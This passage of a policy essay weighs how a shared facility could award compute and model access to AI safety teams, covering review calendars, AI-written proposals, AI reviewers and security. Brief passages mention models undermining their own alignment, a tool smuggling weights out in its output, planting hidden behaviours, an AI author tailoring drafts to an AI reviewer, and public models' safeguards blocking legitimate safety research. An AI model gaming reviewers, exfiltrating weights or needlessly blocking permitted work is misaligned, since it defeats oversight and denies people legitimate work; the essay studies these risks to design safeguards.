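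Progress also seems to be speeding up. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, a nine-month wait covers as much progress as 17 months used to, compared with about 13 months at 1.4 times.

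The estimate comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A host that designed its calendar around today's pace of research could find that calendar too slow within a year or two.

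The delay would matter most in the scenario Gan modelled, where the dangerous period lasts 18 months at full speed. Under JWST's calendar, a team that submitted a proposal on the first day would start work nine months in, and a team that had to wait six months for a deadline would have only three months left.

Some alignment research can wait longer. Geodesic asked whether stories of misbehaving AI teach models to misbehave. That question doesn't depend on the latest model, and the answer would still have been useful nine months later. But a team that wants to test a safeguard before a company releases a model may have only a few weeks.

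### Faster calls

ESO now holds its main call once a year, and in 2026 it added a Fast Track Channel for its Very Large Telescope. Teams submitted proposals to the first fast-track call by 15 June and reviewed one another's by 7 July. ESO (2026) told them to expect results in late July or early August. Observations would run from 1 September to the end of February, so the first teams could start eleven weeks after the submission deadline, though others might wait more than eight months.

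ESO's faster route received 244 proposals asking for about 1,970 hours, with 460 available. The oversubscription of 4.3:1 was comparable to the main call's. To keep the process fast, ESO limited requests to 30 hours (the average was about eight), accepted only ordinary programmes and held no panel meetings.

The Gemini Observatory, which has one telescope in Hawaii and one in Chile, went further with the Fast Turnaround programme it launched in 2015. It took proposals every month, had the applicants review one another's, and let successful teams start about a month after the deadline. An award lasted only three months, so bad weather could prevent a team from observing at all.

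Monthly rounds would be hard to copy in a small field. If 40 alignment teams each applied once a year, a host would receive three or four proposals in an average month, and each would get two or three reviews from the other applicants instead of ALMA's ten. The host could hold a round every three months, with about ten proposals in each, or recruit outside reviewers who agree to be available all year.

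The table compares these calls with some of the supercomputer and synchrotron routes. The third column multiplies each wait by METR's central estimate of 1.9.

| Route | Deadline to earliest start | Same progress at the earlier pace | Who reviews proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| JWST | 9 months | 17 months | Outside panels, some of which meet |
| INCITE | 7½ months | 14 months | Outside panels, which discuss every proposal |
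| ALCC | 5 months | 9½ months | Outside experts, then DOE managers |
| ESO Fast Track | 2½ months | 5 months | Other applicants, without meeting |
| PETRA III trial | About 2 months (expected average, no deadline) | 4 months | Outside reviewers, with a monthly panel |
| Gemini Fast Turnaround | About 1 month | 2 months | Other applicants, without meeting |

Only Gemini comes close to the days-to-weeks target in Alam's slides. The quickest review routes also involve the least discussion, so a panel that meets should still review a million-chip-hour experiment.

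### More proposals for the same reviewers

Fast review also requires enough reviewers, and demand for JWST time is growing quickly. According to Universe Today's *Demand for JWST's Observational Time Hits A New Peak*, the telescope received 1,173 proposals in its first cycle, 2,377 in its fourth, 2,930 in its fifth and 3,639 in its sixth.

STScI has responded by cutting back on discussion. *JWST New Features and Updates* moves most Small proposals, which numbered about 1,000 in Cycle 5, to the External panels, which never meet. In Cycle 6, reviewers would no longer meet to discuss the planet team's 40-hour request. STScI also warns that anyone who leads a Cycle 6 proposal may have to review proposals in Cycle 7 or find a teammate to do it.

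Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz don't attribute the record number of proposals to AI, although AI makes proposals much easier to write. They ask applicants to be "thoughtful" about using it and remind them that the selection isn't a lottery in which more entries improve the odds. Applicants must declare their use of generative AI, and STScI does not accept proposals that cite papers an AI made up. Problems with AI were among the reasons for disqualifications and warnings in Cycle 5.

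The number of scientists leading proposals also rose by almost 17% in Cycle 5, Gizmodo reports, while the number of proposals grew by 23%. Most of the growth seems to have come from new applicants rather than from the same people submitting more. AI may have helped some of them write a first proposal, but JWST's results would have attracted many of them anyway.

*Usage of Artificial Intelligence by ESO Telescope Users* (Nazari, Jerabkova and Patat, 2025) reports a survey of 827 people, in which 20–30% used language models to prepare proposals and about 3% used them to review proposals. Usage has probably risen since then. The survey doesn't show whether those who used language models submitted more proposals than they would have without them.

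Research funders have seen similar growth. Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026) describes an analysis of 12 funders by the Research on Research Institute. Applications rose by an average of 57% between 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 2025. Applications for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships rose by 142%. Despite the headline, Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who wrote the study, say that nobody can yet establish whether or how AI use caused the increase, though they cite other studies that make a link likely.

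The applications also improved. Only 5% fell below the quality threshold in 2025, compared with 20% in 2018. The improvement makes a committee's work harder, because reviewers are better at spotting bad proposals than at ranking good ones. Rees and Wilsdon expect reviewers to face "largely arbitrary choices" if the trend continues. They recommend giving less weight to the written proposal and more to the applicants' track records, which would undo much of what observatories gained by hiding names.

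Some organisations have limited submissions without waiting for proof. In July 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, limited each lead researcher to six applications a year. According to UIC's *NIH to Limit AI Use, Cap P.I. Grant Applications* (2025), the NIH had recently seen some researchers submit large numbers of applications. The NIH also refuses applications that AI has substantially written, a rule that Rees and Wilsdon consider unenforceable. In October 2026, arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, limited each submitter to two papers a month and called this a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363, and rose to 42,152 in the first month of the cap.

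Widespread AI use and rapid growth in proposals are both well documented, but it is still an inference that AI caused the growth. STScI could test this, because its applicants now have to declare their use of AI. If proposals that declared AI use accounted for most of the growth, the inference would be much stronger, although some applicants may not declare it. A host for AI research should probably plan for rapid growth either way, since its applicants would be among the heaviest users of AI.

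### AI reviewers

If AI can write proposals in minutes, it could also review them in minutes, and a nine-month calendar would be unnecessary. Liu and colleagues tested how AI reviewers treat plans written by people and by AI.

Experts supplied a title, a background paragraph and a goal for each of eight projects in physics, astrophysics and cosmology. For each project, a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan, and ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote another from the same material, using a fixed prompt and no revisions. Four senior scientists and two newer AI models then graded the 8 human-written and 24 AI-written plans with authorship hidden, scoring each from 1 to 5 on clarity, methods, resources and feasibility.

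| Reviewer | Average for human-written plans | Average for AI-written plans |
|---|---|---|
| Four scientists | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.47 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 3.47 | 4.41 |

The scientists rated the human-written and AI-written plans almost identically, while the AI reviewers preferred the AI-written plans by about 0.9 points. The AI reviewers agreed with the scientists about the human-written plans but gave the AI-written ones higher marks. Both AI reviewers scored ChatGPT's plans highest, so they didn't favour their own maker's model. Their preference was strongest for clarity and weakest for the choice of methods, which suggests that polished style was part of the appeal.

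Both AI reviewers also correctly identified every plan as AI-written or human-written, while the scientists recognised 79% of the AI-written plans and 72% of the human-written ones. Knowing who wrote the plans might have influenced the AI reviewers' scores, but the gap remained when the team had a model grade the plans before it guessed who wrote them.

Liu and colleagues call this a bias, but their experiment can't show that the scientists' scores were right, because nobody carried out the plans. The four scientists also co-wrote the study and often disagreed. They preferred the human-written plan in five of the eight projects, so a few weak human plans account for much of the apparent tie. The test covered one-page plans for ideas that people had already chosen, while a real committee also has to judge whether an idea is worth pursuing.

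Even so, a host would be unwise to let these models rank proposals. They preferred the AI-written plans on average in all eight projects, so applicants would soon learn to have an AI rewrite their proposals. A team that wrote carefully in its own words would rank lower for no scientific reason.

*AstroReview* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a system built specifically for reviewing telescope proposals. One stage checks a proposal's novelty and scientific merit, and another checks whether the observations are feasible. In the last stage, several simulated reviewers grade the proposal, and the system combines their reports into a decision, then runs a final check for errors and unsupported claims.

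They tested only the last stage, because they had no full proposals. Observatories keep rejected proposals confidential, and the Hubble catalogue they used contains only the abstracts of successful ones. They therefore made their own "rejected" proposals by deleting some sentences from the 13,411 accepted abstracts, shuffling the rest, and replacing precise details with vague phrases. The system then had to accept the originals and reject the damaged versions.

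| Version of the last stage | Originals accepted | Damaged versions rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulated reviewer | 80% | 58% | 69% |
| Several reviewers and a combined decision | 81% | 48% | 64% |
| The same, with a final check | 87% | 47% | 67% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the 87%, but the full system also accepted 53% of the damaged abstracts. Its extra steps mainly made it more lenient, and on average it did slightly worse than a single simulated reviewer. JWST accepts fewer than one proposal in ten, so a system that accepts more than half of the damaged abstracts would be of little use there.

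A second experiment had an AI author revise drafts in response to the system's comments. The acceptance rate rose from about 33% to 99% after one revision, even though the average score fell by almost a point. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a large improvement, but the AI author may only have tailored the drafts to the reviewer, since the same model played both roles and no astronomer checked the revisions.

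The model they used, Qwen-2.5-72B, is old by the standards of late 2026, and current models would probably do better. But a host would still need to test them on proposals that a real committee had rejected. The host could have reviewers grade a round as usual, secretly run an AI reviewer on the same proposals, and compare the results before letting the AI affect any award.

AI could help sooner with narrower tasks whose answers people can verify, such as checking whether a team's code runs, whether its chip-hour estimate adds up, or whether another team has already done the experiment. Ranking proposals is also sensitive at a facility that studies its own models, because an AI reviewer might be judging proposals to look for dangerous behaviour in itself.

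### When agents run the experiments

AI agents also speed up the research that follows an award. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, so the success rate on all two-to-four-hour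 research work could be lower.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. This makes it risky to design a review system around what agents can't yet do.

A proposal that lists every experiment makes little sense for this kind of research. At half an hour per attempt, one of Chen and colleagues' alignment agents could make about 13,000 attempts in the nine months between JWST's proposal deadline and its first observations. A committee could more usefully approve a question, a budget and limits on what the agents may do, then review the results.

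Agents would also increase demand. In the earlier example of a 25% floor, if agents let every safety team run three times as many experiments, requests would rise from 40 million to 120 million chip-hours, and oversubscription from 1.6:1 to 4.8:1. The committee would then have to turn down almost four-fifths of the requested time.

Awards should also include compute for AI agents, because a safety team whose award covered only its experiments would work much more slowly than a capability team with unlimited agents. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. At the $2.50 per chip-hour assumed earlier, $2,400 a day would buy 240,000 chip-hours over 250 working days, enough for twelve of Geodesic's training runs. The true cost to a host would be lower than the list price.

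### Standing awards, rolling review and caps

The simplest way to avoid waiting for a decision on every experiment is to give teams a regular allocation of compute, much as ESRF allocates facility time to groups. Suppose 40 alignment teams each want to run 12 experiments a year. Reviewing each team twice a year would involve 80 proposals, compared with 480 if every experiment needed its own.

The drawback is that a bad choice lasts for the whole award. ESRF first approves groups for two years, which at METR's central estimate would cover nearly four years of progress at the earlier pace. Six months would be a better length for AI, with renewal based on how the team used its time. Renewing on that basis favours teams with a record, so the host would also need to reserve some of the floor for newcomers, and could hide applicants' names when it awards that part.

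Rolling review would suit these newcomers, since they could apply whenever they had an idea, but it stays fast only while reviewers can keep up. Suppose a panel can review 50 proposals a month and receives 50. If applications then rise by 57%, as they did at the 12 funders, the backlog grows by about 28 proposals a month. After a year it reaches around 340, and a new proposal waits almost seven months for a decision.

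Distributed review copes better with growth, and it discourages teams from submitting too many proposals, since a team that submitted five under ALMA's rule would owe 50 reviews. This works only if people write the reviews themselves, but a team that used AI to write its proposals might also use it to write its reviews.

A cap on submissions would protect reviewers more directly. If the host allowed each of the 40 teams two open proposals, there would never be more than 80 to review at once. The cap has to apply to teams, because a large group can easily get around a limit on individuals. The NIH limits each lead researcher to six applications a year, so a laboratory with ten of them can submit 60. Even under a fair cap, a team with only two chances may leave out its most unusual idea.

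The host could combine these methods by putting most of the floor into six-month standing awards and using rolling review, with a cap, for small requests from everyone else. Urgent work could use discretionary time. With enough reviewers, a newcomer might wait a few weeks, and an established team could often start at once.

Security checks would then become the main delay. A team with a standing award won't have designed most of its experiments when the award begins, so the security team can't approve each one in advance. It could instead approve a range of models, tools and network access, and individually check only the experiments outside that range. Those checks would need a deadline of a few days. Otherwise, a team that wanted to study a model's most dangerous behaviour could still be waiting for approval when its six-month award ended.

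## What model access researchers need beyond compute

Model access, meaning what a researcher may do with a model, is separate from compute. An alignment team could win a million chip-hours and still be unable to run its experiment because the host won't let it look inside the model it wants to study. Some studies need very little compute. Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, estimate that one study of anti-Muslim bias in OpenAI's GPT-3 probably used less than $100 of compute. The study depended much more on OpenAI letting outsiders send the model questions.

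### From queries to training records

The table lists the main kinds of access, starting with the one that companies grant most freely.

| Access | What the researcher can do | A study that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send the model text and read its answers | Measuring how often it tells users what they want to hear |
| Fine-tuning | Train it further on chosen examples | Testing whether a safeguard survives further training |
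| Activations | Read, and sometimes change, the numbers inside the model as it works | Building a lie detector from the model's internal state |
| Weights | Run or alter any part of the model | Deleting dangerous knowledge and trying to restore it |
| Training records | See the training data, intermediate versions and logs | Finding out when and why a model began to deceive |

Queries are enough for many tests of behaviour, but researchers may need far fewer of them if the host returns more than the model's answers. Suppose a model gives a deceptive one-word answer to a question once in 10,000 tries. A researcher who sees only the answers would have to ask about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the host also shows the probability of each possible word, one query could be enough. The host can also offer a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, so that a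 test measures the model's abilities and not just its safeguards.

Fine-tuning is central to alignment research because many methods for improving a model's behaviour are forms of further training. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) examined 66 safety papers and found that almost three-quarters of those on alignment involved fine-tuning a model. Some projects also need to change how the training penalises mistakes, which a basic fine-tuning service that accepts only example answers doesn't allow.

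Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. A researcher could record them while the model gives true and false answers, train a small program to distinguish the two, and test whether it detects lies in new conversations. To find out what causes the lies, the researcher would also have to change some activations and see whether the answers change.

The weights, or parameters, are the model itself, so a researcher with full use of them can try almost anything, including experiments that the host's software doesn't support. The researcher doesn't necessarily need to take a copy away, since most experiments would run just as well on the host's machines.

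Training records help to explain where a behaviour came from. Geodesic controlled its models' training data, so it could show that stories about AI changed their behaviour. Without seeing the training data, a researcher who finds similar behaviour in a company's model can only guess at the cause. Saved versions from earlier in training would show when the behaviour appeared, and logs of everyday use would show whether it happens outside tests. Bucknall and Trager mention an author who attributed a model's behaviour to a particular training method, then heard from credible sources that the company had never used that method on it.

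These kinds of access can't be strictly ranked, because a team studying training data may never need the weights, and access to the weights may leave a team knowing nothing about the training data. Proposals should therefore request each kind separately, along with enough time to use it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK's AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

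Researchers can download some models and study their weights freely, as Geodesic does with Nemotron 3 Super. But downloadable models are usually weaker than the leading companies' best, and some behaviour appears only in the most capable models. Seven of the 12 researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed, all of them academics, said that access determined which projects they pursued.

### What a visitor could take away

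An astronomer who wastes 40 hours on JWST still leaves the telescope there for the next team, and can't take it away. A model's weights are a file, so anyone who copies the file has the whole model. In February 2023, Meta sent LLaMA to approved outside researchers. The full weights then appeared on a public file-sharing network, and Meta couldn't recall the copies. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) attributes the leak to a mixture of human and technical errors and weak protections.

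Someone with a copy of a model can also retrain it for harm. Hurel and colleagues describe WormGPT, a criminal tool whose creator claimed to have trained a downloadable model on data about malware. One careless visitor could therefore cause damage far beyond their own project.

The Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, published their report with Google's support. It draws on 39 experts to rate the risks of each kind of access. It rates the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous, because an intruder could remove safeguards or plant a hidden behaviour that affects every later user. Queries are among the least dangerous, though a competitor with enough answers could still use them to train an imitation. These ratings are expert judgements, and some of the threats are still hypothetical.

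Small disclosures can matter too. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders can use word probabilities to help work out a model's size, and that evaluators who visit several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge between them. They suggest safeguards that other industries already use, such as staff screening, visitor escorts, on-site reading rooms and accounts that expire automatically. A host could also log everything visitors do and keep the weights on machines that can't export files.

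Vetting is hard to combine with anonymous review, because security staff need to know who is applying. The host could hide names from the panel and vet only the teams the panel ranks highly, much as STScI leaves technical review until last. But if vetting takes two months, every award starts two months later. Letting researchers apply for clearance once and use it for several years of proposals would avoid most of that delay. The host would also need clear vetting standards, or it could exclude small alignment groups just because they lack the backing of a well-known institution.

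### Controlled use without handing over the model

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an option between releasing a model's weights and refusing access. People use the AI system through a controlled interface that doesn't give them what they would need to copy it or evade the rules. Because the model stays on the developer's machines, the developer can limit what each user does, watch for misuse and withdraw access later.

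Withholding part of the software doesn't give the same control. Microsoft researchers released the chatbot DialoGPT without the code that produced its text because they worried about offensive answers. Shevlane points out that users could either get no text or find replacement code online and use the chatbot however they liked.

Structured access can go well beyond ordinary queries. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), suggests giving researchers special logins with deeper access than commercial users get, and saved versions of a model from different stages of training. It also suggests that a trusted, neutral third party could decide which uses to allow.

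Bucknall and Trager's survey shows that the interfaces of 2023 fell far short of researchers' needs. Of its 66 papers, 44 were about alignment or interpretability, and none of those relied only on a company's interface. Twenty-five studied models built by the researchers' own organisation, 17 used downloadable models, and two combined several kinds of access. The search began with papers from five AI companies and safety groups, so the sample overrepresents insiders, but the absence of interface-only work is still striking.

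They recommend a dedicated research interface that would let researchers fine-tune models, see word probabilities and information about training, and compare related models that differ in one respect, such as size. It would also keep old models available so that other teams could repeat an experiment. A facility would need to do the same, or a team could lose its model halfway through a six-month award.

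Interpretability research is harder to do through an interface. One interviewee thought researchers could map where a model processes certain information without seeing the exact numbers. Another replied that even this would reveal a lot about the model's design.

Heim and Anderljung proposed building structured access into the national compute programme that became the NAIRR. The programme would host models, and researchers could spend their compute budgets on querying these or models hosted by other organisations. Researchers could easily access most models but would have to apply separately to use those with high potential for misuse. Models that researchers trained with the programme's compute would normally become available to others through the same interface.

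Getting companies to contribute their models is the difficult part. Heim and Anderljung suggest paying them. Chatham House thinks an international, CERN-like body focused on safety probably wouldn't control the most capable models and would depend on companies to share information. It also doubts that companies' voluntary promises of access will mean much without regulation.

### Who gets access now

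In 2025 and 2026, companies gave their deepest access mainly to organisations that evaluate models, under private agreements. OpenAI, for example, gave outside teams secure access to early versions of GPT-5 so they could test for deception and other risks.

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) reports that a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton listed conditions in response. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to its internal systems in October. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show that evaluators may not be allowed to publish everything they can see.

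OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. The agreements cover the scope of each assessment, a secure environment on site, disputes, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication. Two of the projects show how specific the access is:

- Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment during training, testing and use inside OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI agreed to let the group publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.
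- Staff from Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Critics say this is much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

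Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but agrees that they don't fulfil the September promise. He also points out that nobody forced OpenAI to allow them. That is to the company's credit, but it also means OpenAI could decline to renew them.

Developers can refuse governments too. Hurel and colleagues report that AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. But Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites reports that AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Kelly describes this as the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a new model.

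The European Union comes closest to giving outsiders a right of access. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI promise independent evaluators sufficient information, time, resources and access, including access to models' internals and to versions without safeguards where appropriate. The code doesn't define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues suggest matching access to risk, with queries for a minor update and full access to internals for a large jump in capability. Even if read generously, the code would help evaluators who assess a model's risks more than researchers with their own questions.

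Researchers without such agreements mostly use the public versions of models, whose safeguards can block safety work. In comments on *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, several researchers complained that the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model had blocked or would block their work. One commenter wrote that Apollo had no version of Fable without its restrictions on AI research, while another noted that OpenAI had given METR an unrestricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some commenters thought evaluators should stay quiet about special access because publicity might bring the companies more requests and make them less generous, but others found this far too accommodating.

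The post mainly concerns researchers who want to use the best models as assistants, rather than study them. It uses a forecast in which the best internal model speeds up software research 84-fold, while a model three months older speeds it up only ninefold. According to the post, these figures probably overstate the gap for outsiders, who do other kinds of work. But if progress accelerates like this, a safety team restricted to public models could fall far behind the host's own researchers, however many chip-hours it had.

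In all of these special arrangements, the company chooses its partners and negotiates what they may examine, whereas an observatory issues a call for proposals. Geodesic wants to find out how models learn to misbehave, not check a company's claims, so it would have no obvious place to apply.

### Awarding access along with hours

A shared facility could award access and compute in a single decision. Applicants would state the least access they need to answer their research question, and reviewers would judge whether the science justified it, much as JWST's reviewers judge whether a project needs JWST. Bucknall and Trager suggest a similar arrangement for companies, with a board independent of the company's own research reviewing each request. They acknowledge that it would be hard to decide fairly who qualifies for each level of access and what counts as research.

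Suppose a team asks for 200,000 chip-hours, permission to read and change activations in the host's newest model, and 20 saved versions from its training. The panel might approve access to the activations but decide five versions would be enough. Security staff could then require the team to work on site, using a copy of the model that no one else relies on, so that any changes would disappear when the project ended.

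Security staff would need a veto, as at ESRF, but the facility's charter could limit it to cases where a team member fails vetting, the experiment could leak the model or release it from its test environment, or the law forbids the work. The charter could also bar refusals based on embarrassing results or competition with the host's own researchers.

Commercial secrecy is harder to define, because a company that contributes a model could claim that almost any detail is a trade secret. The facility could require the company to list what is off limits when it joins. Applicants would then know the restrictions before writing a proposal, and the company couldn't add new ones later to avoid awkward questions.

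Security staff who refuse a request should identify the unsafe part and offer a safer alternative where one exists. If they refused access to the activations but left the team its 200,000 chip-hours, the host could report that it had delivered all the promised compute, even though the award would be nearly worthless without the activations. The host should therefore publish whether each team received the access it was promised. The award terms should also state how long the host can delay publication and what it can remove, and an outside reviewer with security clearance should be able to check those cuts against the full results.

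### Letting staff run the experiment

Shevlane describes an AI equivalent of mailing samples to a synchrotron. A researcher uploads a tool for analysing a model's internals, the developer runs it, and the researcher gets back only the results. Bucknall and Trager describe a way to prepare such a tool, in which the researcher writes and debugs the code on a mock version of the system, then has it run remotely on the real one.

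Staff would still have to check the results, since a dishonest researcher could write a tool that hides pieces of the weights in its output. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 120 billion parameters takes up about 240 gigabytes. A limit of one gigabyte a day on exports would stretch the theft over eight months and give the host time to notice. The limit would also hinder honest researchers who wanted to export large sets of activations, so they would have to do more of their analysis on the host's machines.

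This arrangement works well for measurements that a team can specify in advance, such as running a finished lie detector on a new model. It works much less well for exploratory research, because waiting for staff before every round of changes would slow a team as much as a long queue for chips.

The team would also have to trust the host's staff, who could learn about a promising idea before publication or make a mistake that the team has no way to see. The host could reduce the first risk by employing engineers who work only for visitors. To guard against mistakes, the team could have the staff also run its code on a downloadable model and compare the output with the team's own results from that model. A match would show that the code worked on the host's machines, but not that staff had used the right version of the secret model.

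Visitors also learn from employees, who "help you find your blind spots", as Von Arx told NPR. Researchers who only receive a file of results don't get that help. For exploratory projects, the facility could clear one member of the visiting team to sit with its engineers, so that someone who understands the experiment can ask about a strange result before the next run begins.

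## Alternatives to committee review

A host that has reserved chip-hours and model access for safety research could allocate them without a committee by putting one person in charge, drawing lots, giving every team the same amount, or handing out credits that teams can trade. Research funders, an observatory, NASA and Google have all tried versions of these methods.

### One person decides

DARPA, the US defence research agency founded in 1958 as ARPA, hires technical experts as programme managers for a few years at a time. Each manager gets a budget and a hard problem, and chooses whom to fund. One of the agency's programmes built the ARPANET, the computer network from which the internet grew.

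Petropoulos and colleagues want a CERN for AI to work in a similar way. A candidate for Programme Director would spend three months refining a plan and defending it before the institution's leaders and independent experts. The plan would have to set out a strategy, the resources required, measures of success and dates for checking progress. If the plan passed, the director would have few restrictions on awarding grants, setting challenges and picking partners. The programme would end after five to seven years.

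Experts would review each programme at the start and at agreed milestones, instead of every experiment. This suits alignment research in which one result determines the next experiment, because the programme's director could award more chip-hours on the day the result came in. A director can also back an idea that would get a poor average score from a panel. Petropoulos and colleagues want programmes so ambitious that success in only about 10% of them would justify the rest.

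Observatory directors make similar choices with their discretionary time. In December 1995, Robert Williams, then director of STScI, used his to point the Hubble telescope at an almost empty-looking patch of sky for ten consecutive days. Some prominent astronomers expected it to show very little. The resulting image, the Hubble Deep Field, contained about 3,000 galaxies, some so distant that their light had been travelling for most of the history of the universe. STScI released the data to everyone immediately, and other observatories soon studied the same patch. A panel comparing this idea with dozens of ordinary proposals would have had trouble approving it, because it took a lot of time and had no specific target.

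These successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because people remember the ARPANET and the Deep Field and forget the programmes and observations that came to nothing. Nobody knows what a committee would have done with the same resources, either. Petropoulos and colleagues thought in 2025 that it was too early to judge two newer European agencies, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, founded in 2023, and Germany's SPRIN-D, which gained comparable freedom only in December 2023.

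The main danger is that researchers will work on whatever the person who controls the chips likes. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023 and is now chief scientist at Goodfire, told Advisor Perspectives (2026) that some researchers at leading AI companies work on language models because the company wants them to, even if their interests lie elsewhere. He said that compute and promotion attract them, and that they also know "you won't have any accelerators if you don't" (accelerators are AI chips). A director who considered interpretability a dead end could end work on it at a facility without rejecting any proposals, because nobody would bother to write one. Appointing several directors with different views would help, as long as a team rejected by one could apply to another.

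### Drawing lots

Alison Hatt recommended a partial lottery in a study of peer review commissioned by the Advanced Light Source. Reviewers would sort proposals into a few broad grades instead of scoring them precisely, and only proposals in the middle grade, between clear acceptances and clear rejections, would enter a draw. Physics Today reports that no user facility had adopted a lottery by September 2024, although Hatt found them "more receptive than I expected".

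The argument for a lottery is strongest where two panels would choose different proposals from the same pool. In those cases, drawing lots lowers quality little and saves the hours that reviewers spend arguing over the middle of the list. It also leaves less room for favours and prejudice. If both reach the middle grade, a proposal that divides the panel has the same chance as one that everybody finds fairly good.

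The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has used a lottery since 2022 for research grants of up to £10,000. Its scheme is simpler than Hatt's because it accepts nobody outright. The Academy's fellows check each application against a quality threshold, and the roughly 60% that pass enter the draw. In the 2025–26 round, the Academy made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19%. If about 60% passed the threshold in that round too, each application in the draw had roughly a one-in-three chance.

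The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports the early results. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of award holders. The lottery may have encouraged more of them to apply, but it doesn't seem to have improved applicants' odds much, because their share of awards stayed two percentage points below their share of applications. A random draw can't favour anyone, so the remaining gap must come from the quality check or from chance.

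The lottery also increased applications from about 600 a round to more than 1,100, although the Academy had hoped to reduce its assessors' work. Each application may take less time to assess when only the threshold matters, but a host with few qualified alignment reviewers could still struggle with almost twice as many. The Academy doesn't yet know whether the lottery has led to better or worse research. It extended the trial to 2028 partly because the grants last up to two years and three years of data weren't enough to tell.

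Lotteries work badly for research that needs several awards in a row. If each draw gave a team a one-in-three chance, a team that needed three consecutive awards would have a 1-in-27 chance of getting them all. The host could avoid this by letting a winning team keep its compute as long as it makes reasonable progress. It would also have to limit each team to one entry, or a large group could improve its odds by splitting a project into ten entries.

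The size of the award is another problem for lotteries. Most researchers can accept losing a £10,000 grant to bad luck, but they would probably be much less willing to let a draw decide who gets a fifth of the facility's safety compute for the year.

### The same amount for everyone

A host could also stop judging proposals and give every alignment team an equal allowance from a shared pool of compute, datasets and models, like a universal basic income. Nobody would spend weeks on an application, and a team could start as soon as it had an idea. Some of the research would come from people who would never have applied for a grant, or whose ideas would have sounded foolish to a panel.

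The allowances could be large if the floor is generous and the field is small. If 40 alignment teams split 25 million chip-hours equally, each would get 625,000, enough for 31 training runs like Geodesic's. But free compute would attract newcomers, and some existing teams would split up to claim more shares. With 1,000 teams, each would get 25,000 chip-hours, barely more than one run. The host would then need strict rules about who counts as an alignment team, and teams would argue over eligibility instead of the merits of their proposals.

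The host would also have to restrict how teams used their allowances. A small allowance limits how much harm any one team can do, but it doesn't stop a thousand teams from spending most of the compute on projects unrelated to safety. Checking the logs for unrelated work would take far less effort than ranking proposals, though projects only partly related to safety would cause the same classification disputes as before.

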